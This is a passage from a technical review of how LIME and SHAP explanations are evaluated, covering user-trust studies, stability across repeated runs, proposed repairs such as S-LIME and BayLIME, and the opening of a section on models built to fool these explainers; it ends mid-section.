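LIME scores highest in every column, but the simulated users followed different rules for different methods. With LIME and Parzen, the user distrusted a prediction only if removing the untrustworthy words from the explanation's linear model changed that model's prediction. With Greedy and Random, which give no weights, the user distrusted a prediction if even one untrustworthy word was on the list. Since a quarter of the features are untrustworthy, a list of ten words has only about a 6% chance ($0.75^{10}$) of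 containing none, so this user rejects almost everything explained with ten words, however accurate the list is. The fair comparison is therefore between LIME and Parzen, where LIME's lead ranges from about 2 points on random forests to almost 13 on logistic regression.

Even that lead is better evidence of faithfulness than of trust. The oracle checks how predictions change when words are removed, and LIME fits its linear model to the same kind of deletion. The simulated user only applies a calculation, using bad words identified in advance. Unlike a person, it can't overlook one of those words or be persuaded by an explanation that sounds sensible.

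Ribeiro and colleagues also ran an experiment with people, using a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. In its 20 training photos, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations, and only three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. These are large changes in the right direction, but the students never saw a good classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped them tell good classifiers from bad ones or just made them more suspicious.

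Snow is also easy to recognise as a bad reason for calling an animal a wolf. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They trained models to rely on planted signals, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, and asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They warned only one group about possible false signals. Without the warning, none of the three kinds of explanation tested helped people notice the problem. With it, the only kind that helped was one that reports how much a model relies on a concept the user names, and it helped only when the signal was visible. The attribution method in the study, a gradient method called SmoothGrad, was not effective in either group. Users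 in the LIME simulation have the knowledge that the unwarned group lacked.

Simulated users can still be useful for screening. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a machine-learning model to simulate a user and measure how well it answers task questions from a given explanation. Where one explanation gave the simulated user a significant advantage over another, real users showed a similar gap. Chen and colleagues intend their simulations to inform studies with people, not to replace them, and they leave out cognitive biases. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied the approach to professional fraud analysts' work, and none of three explanation methods did detectably better than no explanation. A poor result in simulation probably means more than a good one, because a busy analyst is unlikely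 to get anything useful from an explanation if a tireless simulated user can't.

### Law students and a bail model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether an explanation could make people trust a model they would reject if they saw how it worked. Their model predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They recruited 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, and asked them which of 37 recorded features such a model should and shouldn't use. Race and gender topped the list of features to exclude, while previous jail terms and failures to appear in court topped the list of features to include.

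Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that relies on race and gender and ignores the two features the students most wanted it to use. They call the model a black box, but it is a set of if-then rules, so they could show some students the full model and ask what they thought of it.

They also produced three explanations of the model, written as if-then rules too. These describe the whole model, whereas a LIME or SHAP attribution describes one prediction. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations, assigned at random, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

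| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model's predictions | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Students who saw the third explanation were almost ten times as likely to trust the model as those who saw its real rules. The instructions included a warning that the explanations showed only correlations. Each group had about ten people, and 9.1% corresponds to one person in eleven. Even with such small groups, the gap between 9% and 88% is very unlikely to be chance. The gap between 70% and 88% is about two people and could easily be chance.

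An explanation that omits race can match the predictions of a model that uses it, because other features carry the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case in which two features always have the same value, $x_1=x_2$. The model uses only the forbidden feature, $x_2$, and outputs 1 when $x_2\ge 0$, while the explanation gives the rule as $x_1\ge 0$. The two agree on every person in the data, so the explanation gets a perfect score for agreement despite naming the wrong feature. Changing only $x_2$ would expose the difference, but nobody in the data has unequal values for the two features. High agreement on predictions is therefore only weak evidence of faithfulness.

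The second explanation is also partly false. It mentions jail terms and missed court dates, which the model ignores, yet it led students to the same verdict as the real rules. Their written reasons suggest that they mostly looked for race and gender. They reached the right decision whenever the explanation mentioned these and usually the wrong one when it didn't, regardless of its other errors.

The six students left over from the main study could ask an interactive version questions, such as how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the idea that misleading explanations do less damage when readers can ask about what was left out.

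### Misleading explanations in AI-assisted decisions

A larger user study from 2026 covered a wider range of tasks. Its 205 participants came from a US university and Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from medicine to history, with an AI's answer and a short explanation generated by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and had sound explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had explanations that supported them. The researchers varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was mainly based on.

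The main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

$$\Delta T=\bar{T}_{\text{misleading}}-\bar{T}_{\text{sound}}$$

People who can tell misleading explanations from sound ones should rate the misleading ones much lower. The main result was a difference of −0.06 between the average ratings for misleading explanations (4.53) and sound ones (4.59), which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

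However, that figure covers only the ratings that participants said they based on the explanation, about 65% of the total. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Combining the published averages for all the ratings gives about 4.4 and 4.8, so participants trusted the misleading explanations nearly 0.4 points less. The 65% is also a somewhat selective group, because people who spot a wrong answer will tend to credit their own knowledge and so be excluded. The figure still describes people who have only the explanation to go on, who most need it to be sound.

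Question difficulty mattered more. Participants trusted misleading explanations less than sound ones on easy questions (averages of 3.69 and 4.98) but slightly more on hard questions (4.73 and 4.53). Misleading explanations were also trusted more in health sciences and business, but in mathematics, law and history participants rated them at least a point lower than sound ones.

The study can't show how much trust the explanations added, because nobody saw a wrong answer without an explanation. It is also somewhat unclear what people were rating, because the question on the sample survey screen is about trust in the explanation, but the researchers interpret the ratings as willingness to rely on the answer.

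The researchers also tracked how trust changed over time. After participants caught one misleading explanation, their average trust in the next item was 4.1, and after they caught ten in a row, it was close to 2. After runs of sound explanations, it rose from 4.2 to above 5.8. The researchers conclude that repeated misleading explanations erode trust and that sound ones restore it.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted a misleading explanation as caught if the participant rated it 3 or lower, so someone who rated everything low would produce a run of catches without having learned anything. The recovery is even harder to accept as described. Each person saw only ten sound explanations in a shuffled set of 40 items, and the chance of all ten coming in a row is about one in 27 million. The long runs must have included other items, probably any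 rated 5 or higher.

Two other analyses avoid this problem and found much smaller effects. The next rating differed by about 0.01 points depending on whether the previous explanation was sound or misleading. Over the whole session, trust fell by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 in total. That decline might be due to tiredness, because the survey took 45 minutes on average and no comparison group saw only sound explanations.

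### Scoring deserved trust

If a ranking scored explanations by user trust, Lakkaraju and Bastani's results would put the explanation that hides race and gender first and the model's own rules last. The ranking needs a score that also counts whether the trust was deserved. Trust can go wrong in both directions, as *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) sets out: people over-rely on a system when their trust exceeds its trustworthiness and under-rely on it when their trust falls short. One simple score covers both:

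$$D=P(\text{trust}\mid\text{deserved})-P(\text{trust}\mid\text{undeserved})$$

An explanation that makes everything look good, or everything look bad, moves both terms of the score in the same direction, so it doesn't improve the score. People can often tell good from bad to some extent without help, so their score with an explanation should be compared with their score without one.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave participants science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen to be too hard for them. Participants also saw a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation or none. The $D$ column below is the difference between the two columns before it.

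| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | $D$ | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | n/a |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| The full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |

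People rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, though it also led them to accept the most wrong answers. They rated the full reasoning text least helpful, though it had the highest $D$. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's judgement, and that the other explanations persuaded people without informing them. Their figures don't quite support this, because the full reasoning text did just as well on $D$ and on overall accuracy. With about 100 right and 100 wrong answers per group, each value of $D$ is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the order could easily change in a larger study.

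The bail study had no good model, so it provides only the second term of $D$. An explanation that made every model look prejudiced would have done very well with the law students in that study. The husky experiment also provides only the second term. The LIME simulation provides both terms for four explanation methods, but without real users. The 2026 study of misleading explanations compares deserved with undeserved trust on a rating scale. It can show where readers are vulnerable, but it doesn't compare methods such as LIME and SHAP.

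How experimenters ask about trust also affects the answer. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) had 99 people judge headlines suggested by a language model, some with deliberately false explanations. People trusted the false explanations as much as the others when they rated responses one at a time, but ranked them lower when they compared responses side by side. A loan applicant or a judge normally sees one explanation, so rating one at a time is closer to real use, and a ranking based on side-by-side comparisons would probably overstate how well people detect false explanations.

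None of these experiments can rank LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients on deserved trust, because none showed the three methods' explanations of both good and bad models to people who didn't know in advance which features were bad.

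## LIME and SHAP run repeatedly on the same prediction

Instability is easier to measure than whether an explanation deserves trust, because measuring it requires no participants and no knowledge of the right answer. Warnecke and colleagues ran each method three times per input, and both LIME and SHAP scored low on stability. Other experiments have used up to 200 runs and looked for the causes. The causes matter because some fixes make an explanation more accurate, while others only make it repeatable.

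### Why repeated LIME runs disagree

LIME fits a linear model to synthetic inputs that it draws at random. Most models are curved, so the best straight line depends on which points are in the sample. A run that draws more points from the steep part of the curve gets a steeper line. If the model being explained were exactly linear near the input, almost any sample would give the same coefficients.

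Keeping only a few features makes this worse. LIME often chooses them with LASSO, a form of regression that brings in features one at a time. At each step, LASSO adds the feature that correlates most strongly with the residual, the part of the output that the features already chosen don't explain. If two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny chance difference in correlation determines which one enters, and the other may not appear in the explanation at all.

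Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, show this with a model that really is linear:

$$t=x_1+0.75\,x_2+0.7\,x_3$$

The three features are independent and the output contains no noise. LASSO should pick them in the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$, but with 1,000 samples it picks $x_3$ before $x_2$ in about 20% of runs. In those runs, a two-feature explanation would wrongly include $x_3$ instead of $x_2$. Independent features in a sample of that size typically have chance correlations of about 0.03, not much smaller than the gap of 0.05 between the coefficients of $x_2$ and $x_3$.

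Their main demonstration uses 569 breast tumour samples with 30 measurements each. They trained a random forest of 500 trees to tell malignant tumours from benign ones, picked one test case, and ran LIME on it 100 times with 1,000 synthetic inputs and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations, and their order changed between runs.

Zhou and colleagues then ran LIME 20 times for each of 50 tumours and each of 50 intensive-care patients whose sepsis risk a neural network had predicted. The network takes 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, or 600 features. The table gives the average Jaccard index between runs. The S-LIME columns are for their repaired version of LIME, described below.

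| Top features compared | Tumours, LIME | Tumours, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

LIME is fairly stable on the tumour data. The index for the leading feature averages 0.90, although it was 0.61 in the case used to illustrate the problem. On the sepsis data, an index of 0.34 means that two lists of five features typically share two or three. Stability also depends on the type of model. For a support vector machine trained on the tumour data, the index for five features was only 0.18 in the one case tested.

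Reruns can also change the direction of a feature's estimated effect, which overlap scores don't detect. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) points out that a feature can appear to raise the prediction in one run and lower it in the next.

### Two stability indices for LIME

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed one index for the choice of features and another for their coefficients. The Variables Stability Index is

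$$\mathrm{VSI}=\frac{100}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a\cap F_b|}{p}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs, $F_a$ the set of features in run $a$, and $p$ the number of features per explanation. This is top-k overlap averaged over all pairs of runs and expressed as a percentage.

The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient in each run. For each feature, it calculates the percentage of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, then averages these percentages over all features.

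Visani and colleagues tried both indices on a credit model with 20 features, trained on records from several Italian lenders. They ran LIME ten times on one applicant, keeping seven features. Both indices were high when the kernel width (the $\sigma$ that sets the size of the neighborhood LIME uses around the applicant) and the penalty on large coefficients were sensible. With bad settings, the runs gave contradictory explanations. The check took about 11 seconds on a laptop, so lenders have little reason to skip it.

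A VSI score needs comparing with chance. Random sets of seven features out of 20 would score 35 on average.

A high CSI is weak evidence that the coefficients are stable. Two 95% intervals of equal width fail to overlap only if the coefficients differ by more than 3.92 standard errors, which happens in about 0.6% of pairs of independent runs. So if the formula for the intervals is right, the CSI should be about 99 however much the coefficients vary. For example, a coefficient of 0.10 with an interval from −0.05 to 0.25 counts as agreeing with a coefficient of −0.10 with an interval from −0.25 to 0.05, even though the signs are opposite. A low CSI does indicate a problem. Visani and colleagues also warn that a stable explanation may still describe the model poorly.

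### Comparing LIME with SHAP in LEAF

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* introduces LEAF, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, and uses it to compare LIME with Kernel SHAP on four datasets and six kinds of model. For each combination, LEAF explained 100 cases 50 times each and computed the average Jaccard index between the resulting sets of top features, with either four or eight features per set.

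On a dataset about drug use with 10 features, SHAP gave the same top features every time. LIME was highly stable there only for linear and logistic models and for longer lists, though lists of eight features out of ten can't differ much. On the other three datasets, with 15, 30 and 279 features, SHAP was unstable too, because the program can go through every feature set when there are ten features but has to sample them when there are 15 or more. SHAP still scored slightly higher than LIME on average, but both had very unstable cases, mostly with neural networks and support vector machines. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* concludes that SHAP is not more stable than LIME in general.

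In one of the drug-use cases, SHAP named the same four features in all 50 runs and LIME did not, but this does not settle which explanation is more faithful to the random forest. LIME's linear model agreed better with the forest on synthetic inputs near the case, scoring 0.762 to SHAP's 0.375, though this measure favours LIME, which fits its model to inputs of the same kind. On the case itself, SHAP's four features came closer to the forest's output, scoring 0.949 to LIME's 0.78.

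### What a repair can and cannot do

Let $\phi^*$ be the explanation that a user would get with unlimited computing time, and $\hat\phi$ the explanation from a single run. The expected squared error of a run splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\phi-\phi^*\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbb{E}\hat\phi-\phi^*\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat\phi-\mathbb{E}\hat\phi\rVert^2$$

The first part is squared bias, which measures how far the average run is from the target. The second is variance, which measures how far single runs scatter around their average. Repeated runs measure only the variance, so in a stability test, a fix that reduces variance by adding bias looks like a pure improvement.

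Fixing the seed hides the variance without reducing the error, because the draw it repeats is, on average, as far from $\phi^*$ as any other. A fixed seed does let an auditor check that a lender obtained the output it handed over, but the lender can still choose the seed.

Drawing more samples reduces the random error, but halving it usually takes four times as many samples, each of which is another query to the model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, timed LIME on an image network and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of samples. Within a 20-second limit, LIME could draw only about 100 samples, and three runs of that size gave noticeably different explanations of the same dog photo. Stadler and colleagues suggest choosing the synthetic inputs by statistical experimental design instead of at random, so that each query gives more information about the coefficients.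 They report that this significantly reduces the number of queries.

### A test for the number of samples

S-LIME, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, decides how many samples a case needs. Each time LASSO is about to add a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and accepts the winner only if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat v}{n}}$$

Here $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the candidates' correlations with the residual, $\hat v$ is the estimated variance of their difference for one sample, $n$ is the number of samples, and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 is there because a repeat run would have sampling error of its own. If the gap is too small, S-LIME increases the sample to

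$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2$$

and starts again, where $Z_p$ is the observed gap divided by the square root in the test. If $Z_p$ is 1, for instance, S-LIME needs about 2.7 times as many samples.

S-LIME improved stability at every list length in the table above. It started from 1,000 samples and could go up to 10,000 on the tumours and 100,000 on the sepsis data, so it can need up to a hundred times as many samples as ordinary LIME. If it reaches the cap, it makes one last run without the test, and stability is no longer guaranteed. This happens when two features have nearly equal influence, as with the fifth feature in the tumour example. No practical number of samples will separate an exact tie, and listing the two features as tied would be more informative than running more queries.

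Zhou and colleagues call stability "the most important property of any explanation technique". There is good reason to disagree, because the constant explanation, which gives every applicant the same scores, is perfectly stable but uninformative. Their method is sounder than that claim, because it uses extra samples to reduce variance without changing what LIME estimates.

### Prior knowledge

BayLIME, the method of Zhao and colleagues, combines each new LIME run with an estimate made beforehand. For a single feature, the result is a weighted average:

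$$\hat\beta=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha wn}{\lambda+\alpha wn}\,\beta_{\text{new}}$$

The prior estimate $\mu_0$ counts for $\lambda$ data points. The new run's estimate $\beta_{\text{new}}$ comes from $n$ samples with weight $w$ and precision $\alpha$.

Suppose two LIME runs give a feature weights of 0.10 and 0.20, the prior is 0.30, and BayLIME counts the prior and the data equally. BayLIME then reports 0.20 and 0.25, which halves the gap between the runs. But if the true value is 0.15, the LIME runs are right on average, while the BayLIME runs are 0.075 too high on average. Whether the added stability is worth the bias depends on how good the prior is.

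Zhao and colleagues measured agreement over 200 repeated explanations of house-price predictions, taking their priors from LIME explanations of similar houses. With these priors, BayLIME's agreement was much higher than LIME's when samples were few, but without an informative prior it was no better. If $\lambda$ is large enough, BayLIME returns the prior every time, regardless of the model. They acknowledge that a bad prior can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

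They also have some evidence that priors can help faithfulness. They used two image networks with planted triggers, small patterns that force a wrong prediction, so they knew which part of the image an explanation should highlight. Their priors came from a trigger-detection tool. For one network, the tool's guess missed the trigger completely, yet BayLIME's overlap with the trigger was 0.406, compared with 0.385 for LIME. For the other, the figures were 0.637 and 0.599. The gains are small, but the bad prior did no visible harm in the first network.

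### A different sampling distribution

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) trace LIME's instability on photographs to the weights it gives its samples. LIME divides a photo into regions and hides about half of them at random in each sample. A sample with $h$ hidden regions gets a weight of $\exp(-h/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is 0.25 by default. With 20 regions, a typical sample has ten hidden and a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Even a sample with one hidden region has a weight of only about $10^{-7}$, and samples with at most one hidden region occur about twice in 100,000 draws. The samples therefore have almost no influence on the regression, and its penalty on large coefficients pushes all the scores towards zero, leaving mostly noise.

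In their tests on 100 photos with ten seeds each, LIME's Jaccard index for the top 20 regions was only about 0.4 at the default setting, even with over 2,000 samples. Their repair builds the weights into the sampling. GLIME-Binomial leaves each region visible with probability

$$P(\text{visible})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and then weights all samples equally. Tan and colleagues prove that it has the same target as LIME, and they found it stable with 200 to 400 samples.

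But the result at the default width is suspicious. With $\sigma=0.25$, the formula gives each region about a one in nine million chance of being hidden in a sample. For a photo with 20 regions, more than 99% of 2,000-sample runs would therefore contain only copies of the original photo. Identical copies provide no information for distinguishing the regions, so the regression gives them all the same score in every such run. If the software follows the published formula, GLIME-Binomial is stable at this setting for much the same reason that the constant explanation is. The results for wider settings are more convincing. At $\sigma=0.5$, about 30% of samples hide at least one of 20 regions, and GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer samples than LIME to reach the same stability.

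Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of hiding regions. It was also stable with 200 to 400 samples, and it removes the need to choose a colour for hidden regions. But it measures how the model responds to slight changes, whereas LIME measures how the model responds when part of the photo is missing. A user might reasonably prefer either measurement, but better agreement between GLIME-Gauss runs doesn't mean that they estimate what LIME measures more accurately.

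### Document images and binned ages

How LIME divides an image also affects its stability. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, using several ways of dividing the page. Two of these, Quickshift and SLIC, group neighbouring pixels that look alike. The others follow the page layout, using text boxes from character-recognition software or a plain grid. The paper measures agreement between runs by the average rank correlation of the region scores. Insertion tracks the network's confidence as regions are revealed on a blank page, from the highest score down, so a high value is good. Deletion tracks it as regions are hidden in the same order, so a low value is good.

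| Regions | Agreement between runs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one region for the rest | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

The text boxes beat the pixel-based methods on all three measures. They also helped reveal that the network relied on identification codes printed on the documents, a shortcut that the pixel-based regions often obscured. The methods ranked differently on stability and correctness. The grid was the most repeatable, probably in part because it had only 16 scores to estimate, but the text boxes did better on insertion and deletion. Treating everything outside the text boxes as one extra region gave more repeatable explanations than SLIC but much worse insertion and deletion scores.

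Instability also makes it hard to tell whether anything else has changed an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* kept an income-prediction model fixed and replaced each person's exact age with a representative value for an age band, using six different sets of bands. It then compared the change in the score each explainer gave to age with a noise floor, which is how much that score changes when the explainer is rerun on the same input. SHAP's score changed by more than its noise floor under all six sets of bands, with median ratios from 2.4 to 59, while LIME's did so under only two.

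LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between reruns than SHAP, so binning had to change its explanations more to exceed the noise floor, which is the variation between reruns. This may explain why LIME appeared less affected by binning. The test is also stricter than necessary because it used the same random draws before and after binning but different draws to measure the floor. Shared draws cancel much of the noise, so a change below the floor may still be real. Binning hardly changed the order of the features under either explainer, and for LIME a rerun changed it more than binning did.

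### SHAP with a new background sample

The most detailed study of repeated SHAP runs is the one by Hwang and colleagues that included Alice, the refused loan applicant. For each case, they drew 100 background examples at random and computed a SHAP explanation, then repeated this with four more seeds for the random draw. This gave five explanations per case, which can be compared in ten pairs.

The largest effects were on Give Me Some Credit (GMSC), a public dataset of 45,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell seriously behind on payments. It has ten features, so only the background sample changes between runs. LEAF also used a ten-feature dataset and found SHAP perfectly repeatable there, which is possible only if the background stays the same. A lender who draws new background data each time should expect results closer to those of Hwang and colleagues.

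The table gives results for one type of neural network, the FT-Transformer, as percentages of all pairs of runs.

| Dataset | Features | Different top three | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 24% | n/a |
| GMSC | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

For 67.7% of GMSC borrowers, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. This is far from random, since two random rankings of ten features would have different top features 90% of the time. It would still be a serious problem for anyone who tells borrowers the main reason for a decision. The percentages average over all 9,000 test borrowers, most of whom were low risks, so the rate among those a lender would refuse could be different.

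GMSC also looks like an exception. On German Credit, the leading feature rarely changed, and the typical applicant had three features that stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Alice's instability is real but very unusual for that dataset. None of her features stayed in the top three that often, her top three changed in all ten comparisons, and her existing credit lines ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th.

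### How much disagreement is large?

Hwang and colleagues wanted a reference for judging these figures, so they simulated rankings with a known amount of disorder. In their simulation, called a Mallows model, rankings are random variations on a common order $\pi_0$:

$$P(\pi)\propto q^{\,d(\pi,\pi_0)}$$

where $d(\pi,\pi_0)$ is the number of feature pairs that the ranking $\pi$ puts in the opposite order from $\pi_0$. A larger $q$ between 0 and 1 allows more disorder. They computed the average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) between the top threes of two simulated rankings, for $q$ of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The smallest average became the threshold, and they counted how many pairs of SHAP runs exceeded it. The 49% for GMSC is such a count.

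Any change in the top-three set exceeds the reference, because the distance between two sets can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, and the threshold for German Credit, for example, is 0.298. "49% exceeded the reference" therefore means only that the top three differed in 49% of comparisons. By the same formula, two simulated rankings with $q=0.3$ would have different top threes about 57% of the time, so SHAP on GMSC was slightly more stable than the mildest reference model. Hwang and colleagues chose the values of $q$ to roughly match the variation they observed, and they describe the references as yardsticks rather than statistical tests. The plain percentages are more informative than the comparison with the threshold.

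A different measure showed almost nothing. Hwang and colleagues also computed the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of scores,

$$\lVert\phi-\phi'\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi_i')^2}$$

and compared it with a reference that divides a fixed total of 0.4 among the features at random. The share of pairs above that reference rounded to 0% on every dataset.

Both results can be true because the scores are often small and close together. One run might give four features scores of 0.020, 0.018, 0.017 and 0.016, and another might give them 0.016, 0.018, 0.017 and 0.020. The leading feature and the top three both change, but the distance between the runs is only 0.006. For a dataset with ten features, the formula for the reference gives a threshold of about 0.125, which is loose for a borrower whose scores add up to much less than 0.4.

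Which measure matters depends on how people use the explanation. An engineer who sees all four scores will realise that the features are practically tied, but a borrower who is told only the top feature will not, and could spend a year working on the wrong thing. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the range of each feature's score and rank over several runs, which would help both readers. A confident prediction can still have an unstable ranking. On GMSC, confident predictions sometimes had less stable explanations than uncertain ones, possibly because their feature scores were smaller.

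### Where SHAP's variation comes from

On the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, retraining the model with a new seed generally changed explanations more than resampling the background data did. The opposite was true on the two large datasets. A lender with little data may therefore gain more from stabilising the model than the explainer.

A larger background sample reduces the variation from resampling. On GMSC, the share of comparisons in which the top three features differed fell from 49% with 100 background examples to 19% with 1,600. One run over all 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, or about ten seconds per borrower. If running time grows in proportion to the background sample, 1,600 examples would take under three minutes per borrower, which is slow for a whole portfolio but practical for a single refusal letter.

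On Diabetes, using the entire training set as background removed the disagreement, because with eight features, only the background is sampled. On German Credit, the neural networks' top three features still differed in about 9–13% of comparisons with the full background. The remaining variation comes from sampling the feature sets, so a larger background can't remove it.

Limiting the number of features makes SHAP's explanations less stable between runs, as it does LIME's. Hwang and colleagues limited SHAP to ten features per explanation on heart-rhythm records with 278 features. The top three features differed between runs in 78–84% of comparisons. In most of these cases, a top-three feature from one run was missing from the other run's ten.

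### K-Means backgrounds

A user can summarise the training data with 100 artificial borrowers instead of drawing 100 real ones at random. K-Means clustering groups similar training examples and represents each group by its average. SHAP then uses these averages as background, giving larger groups more weight. On GMSC, reruns agreed much more closely with this method than with random sampling.

To find out whether the repeatable explanations were also accurate, Hwang and colleagues compared them with a reference that used all 36,000 training examples as background. The cleanest results are for a decision tree:

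| Background | Top three differed from the full-data reference |
|---|---|
| 100 random borrowers | 6% |
| 100 borrowers chosen by CTE | 16% |
| 100 K-Means averages | 89% |

CTE ("compress then explain") selects real examples that together resemble the whole dataset. A random sample of real borrowers gave the right top three 94% of the time, while the K-Means summary consistently got it wrong, 89% of the time. Across all the models, 78–90% of the K-Means explanations had a different top three from the reference, and their scores were roughly three to eight times as far from the reference scores as those from random backgrounds.

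The figures for neural networks are less reliable. SHAP scores plus the average background output should add up to the model's prediction, but for the FT-Transformer on GMSC the totals differed by as much as 0.216 between the sampled runs and the reference run, so something other than the background had changed. The tree models do not have this problem, and the decision tree's result is among the most extreme.

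Averaging can distort the scores. Suppose nine borrowers have no missed payments and one has ten, and the model gives a risk of 1 to anyone with a missed payment and 0 to everyone else. Its average output over the ten real borrowers is 0.1. The average borrower has one missed payment, which the program rounds to the nearest value in the data, zero. The model's output for this summary is 0, so the comparison no longer reflects the one risky borrower. The error is the same on every run, so rerunning the program can't reveal it. With 100 clusters the loss is less drastic, but a model with sharp cut-offs can still give quite different outputs for averages than for real people.

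The K-Means scores compare a borrower with a background of artificial averages instead of real borrowers, so Hwang and colleagues are careful not to call them simply wrong. But someone who asks why their risk is higher than other borrowers' would naturally expect a comparison with real ones. A user who switched to K-Means because it passed a stability test would be giving that person a different comparison without knowing it. In terms of the earlier formula, if the full-data explanation is the target, K-Means removes variance and adds bias.

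### TreeSHAP

For decision trees and ensembles of trees, a version of SHAP called TreeSHAP avoids sampling feature sets by using the structure of the trees to account for every set exactly. Its simplest form also needs no background data. When a tree splits on an absent feature, this form follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples went each way. If 70% of past borrowers went left to a risk of 0.1 and 30% went right to a risk of 0.6, the output without that feature is $0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.6=0.25$. The calculation involves no randomness, so the same trees and the same borrower always give the same scores.

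Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose versions of SHAP even on tree models, to compare all the models on equal terms. Their instability figures for tree models therefore don't apply to a lender who uses TreeSHAP. An outside auditor who can only query the model can't use TreeSHAP, because it needs access to the trees themselves.

TreeSHAP can weight branches by training counts or average over background data. With background data, it is deterministic only for a given background, and a fresh sample of borrowers will change the scores. The two methods can give different scores for the same prediction, and rerunning them will not help the user choose between them.

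## A discriminatory model that LIME and SHAP report as harmless

Unlike the experiments on repeated runs, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when the model's owner wants the explanations to be wrong. In its scenario, a company wants to use a discriminatory model for decisions about parole, bail or credit. Regulators and customers can send the model inputs and see its outputs, and they use LIME or SHAP to judge whether it is acceptable. The company therefore wants a model that discriminates against real people but gets harmless-looking explanations.

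Such a model is possible because many of the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on do not resemble real cases. Adding random noise to a count, for example, can produce a defendant with 2.4 previous offences. Slack and colleagues compressed all the features into two dimensions and plotted LIME's artificial inputs next to real records, and the two groups were still visibly different. A model that can detect artificial inputs can apply one rule to them and another to real people, so the explanation may accurately describe a rule that the model never applies to anyone.

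### The decoy experiment

Slack and colleagues used three public datasets:

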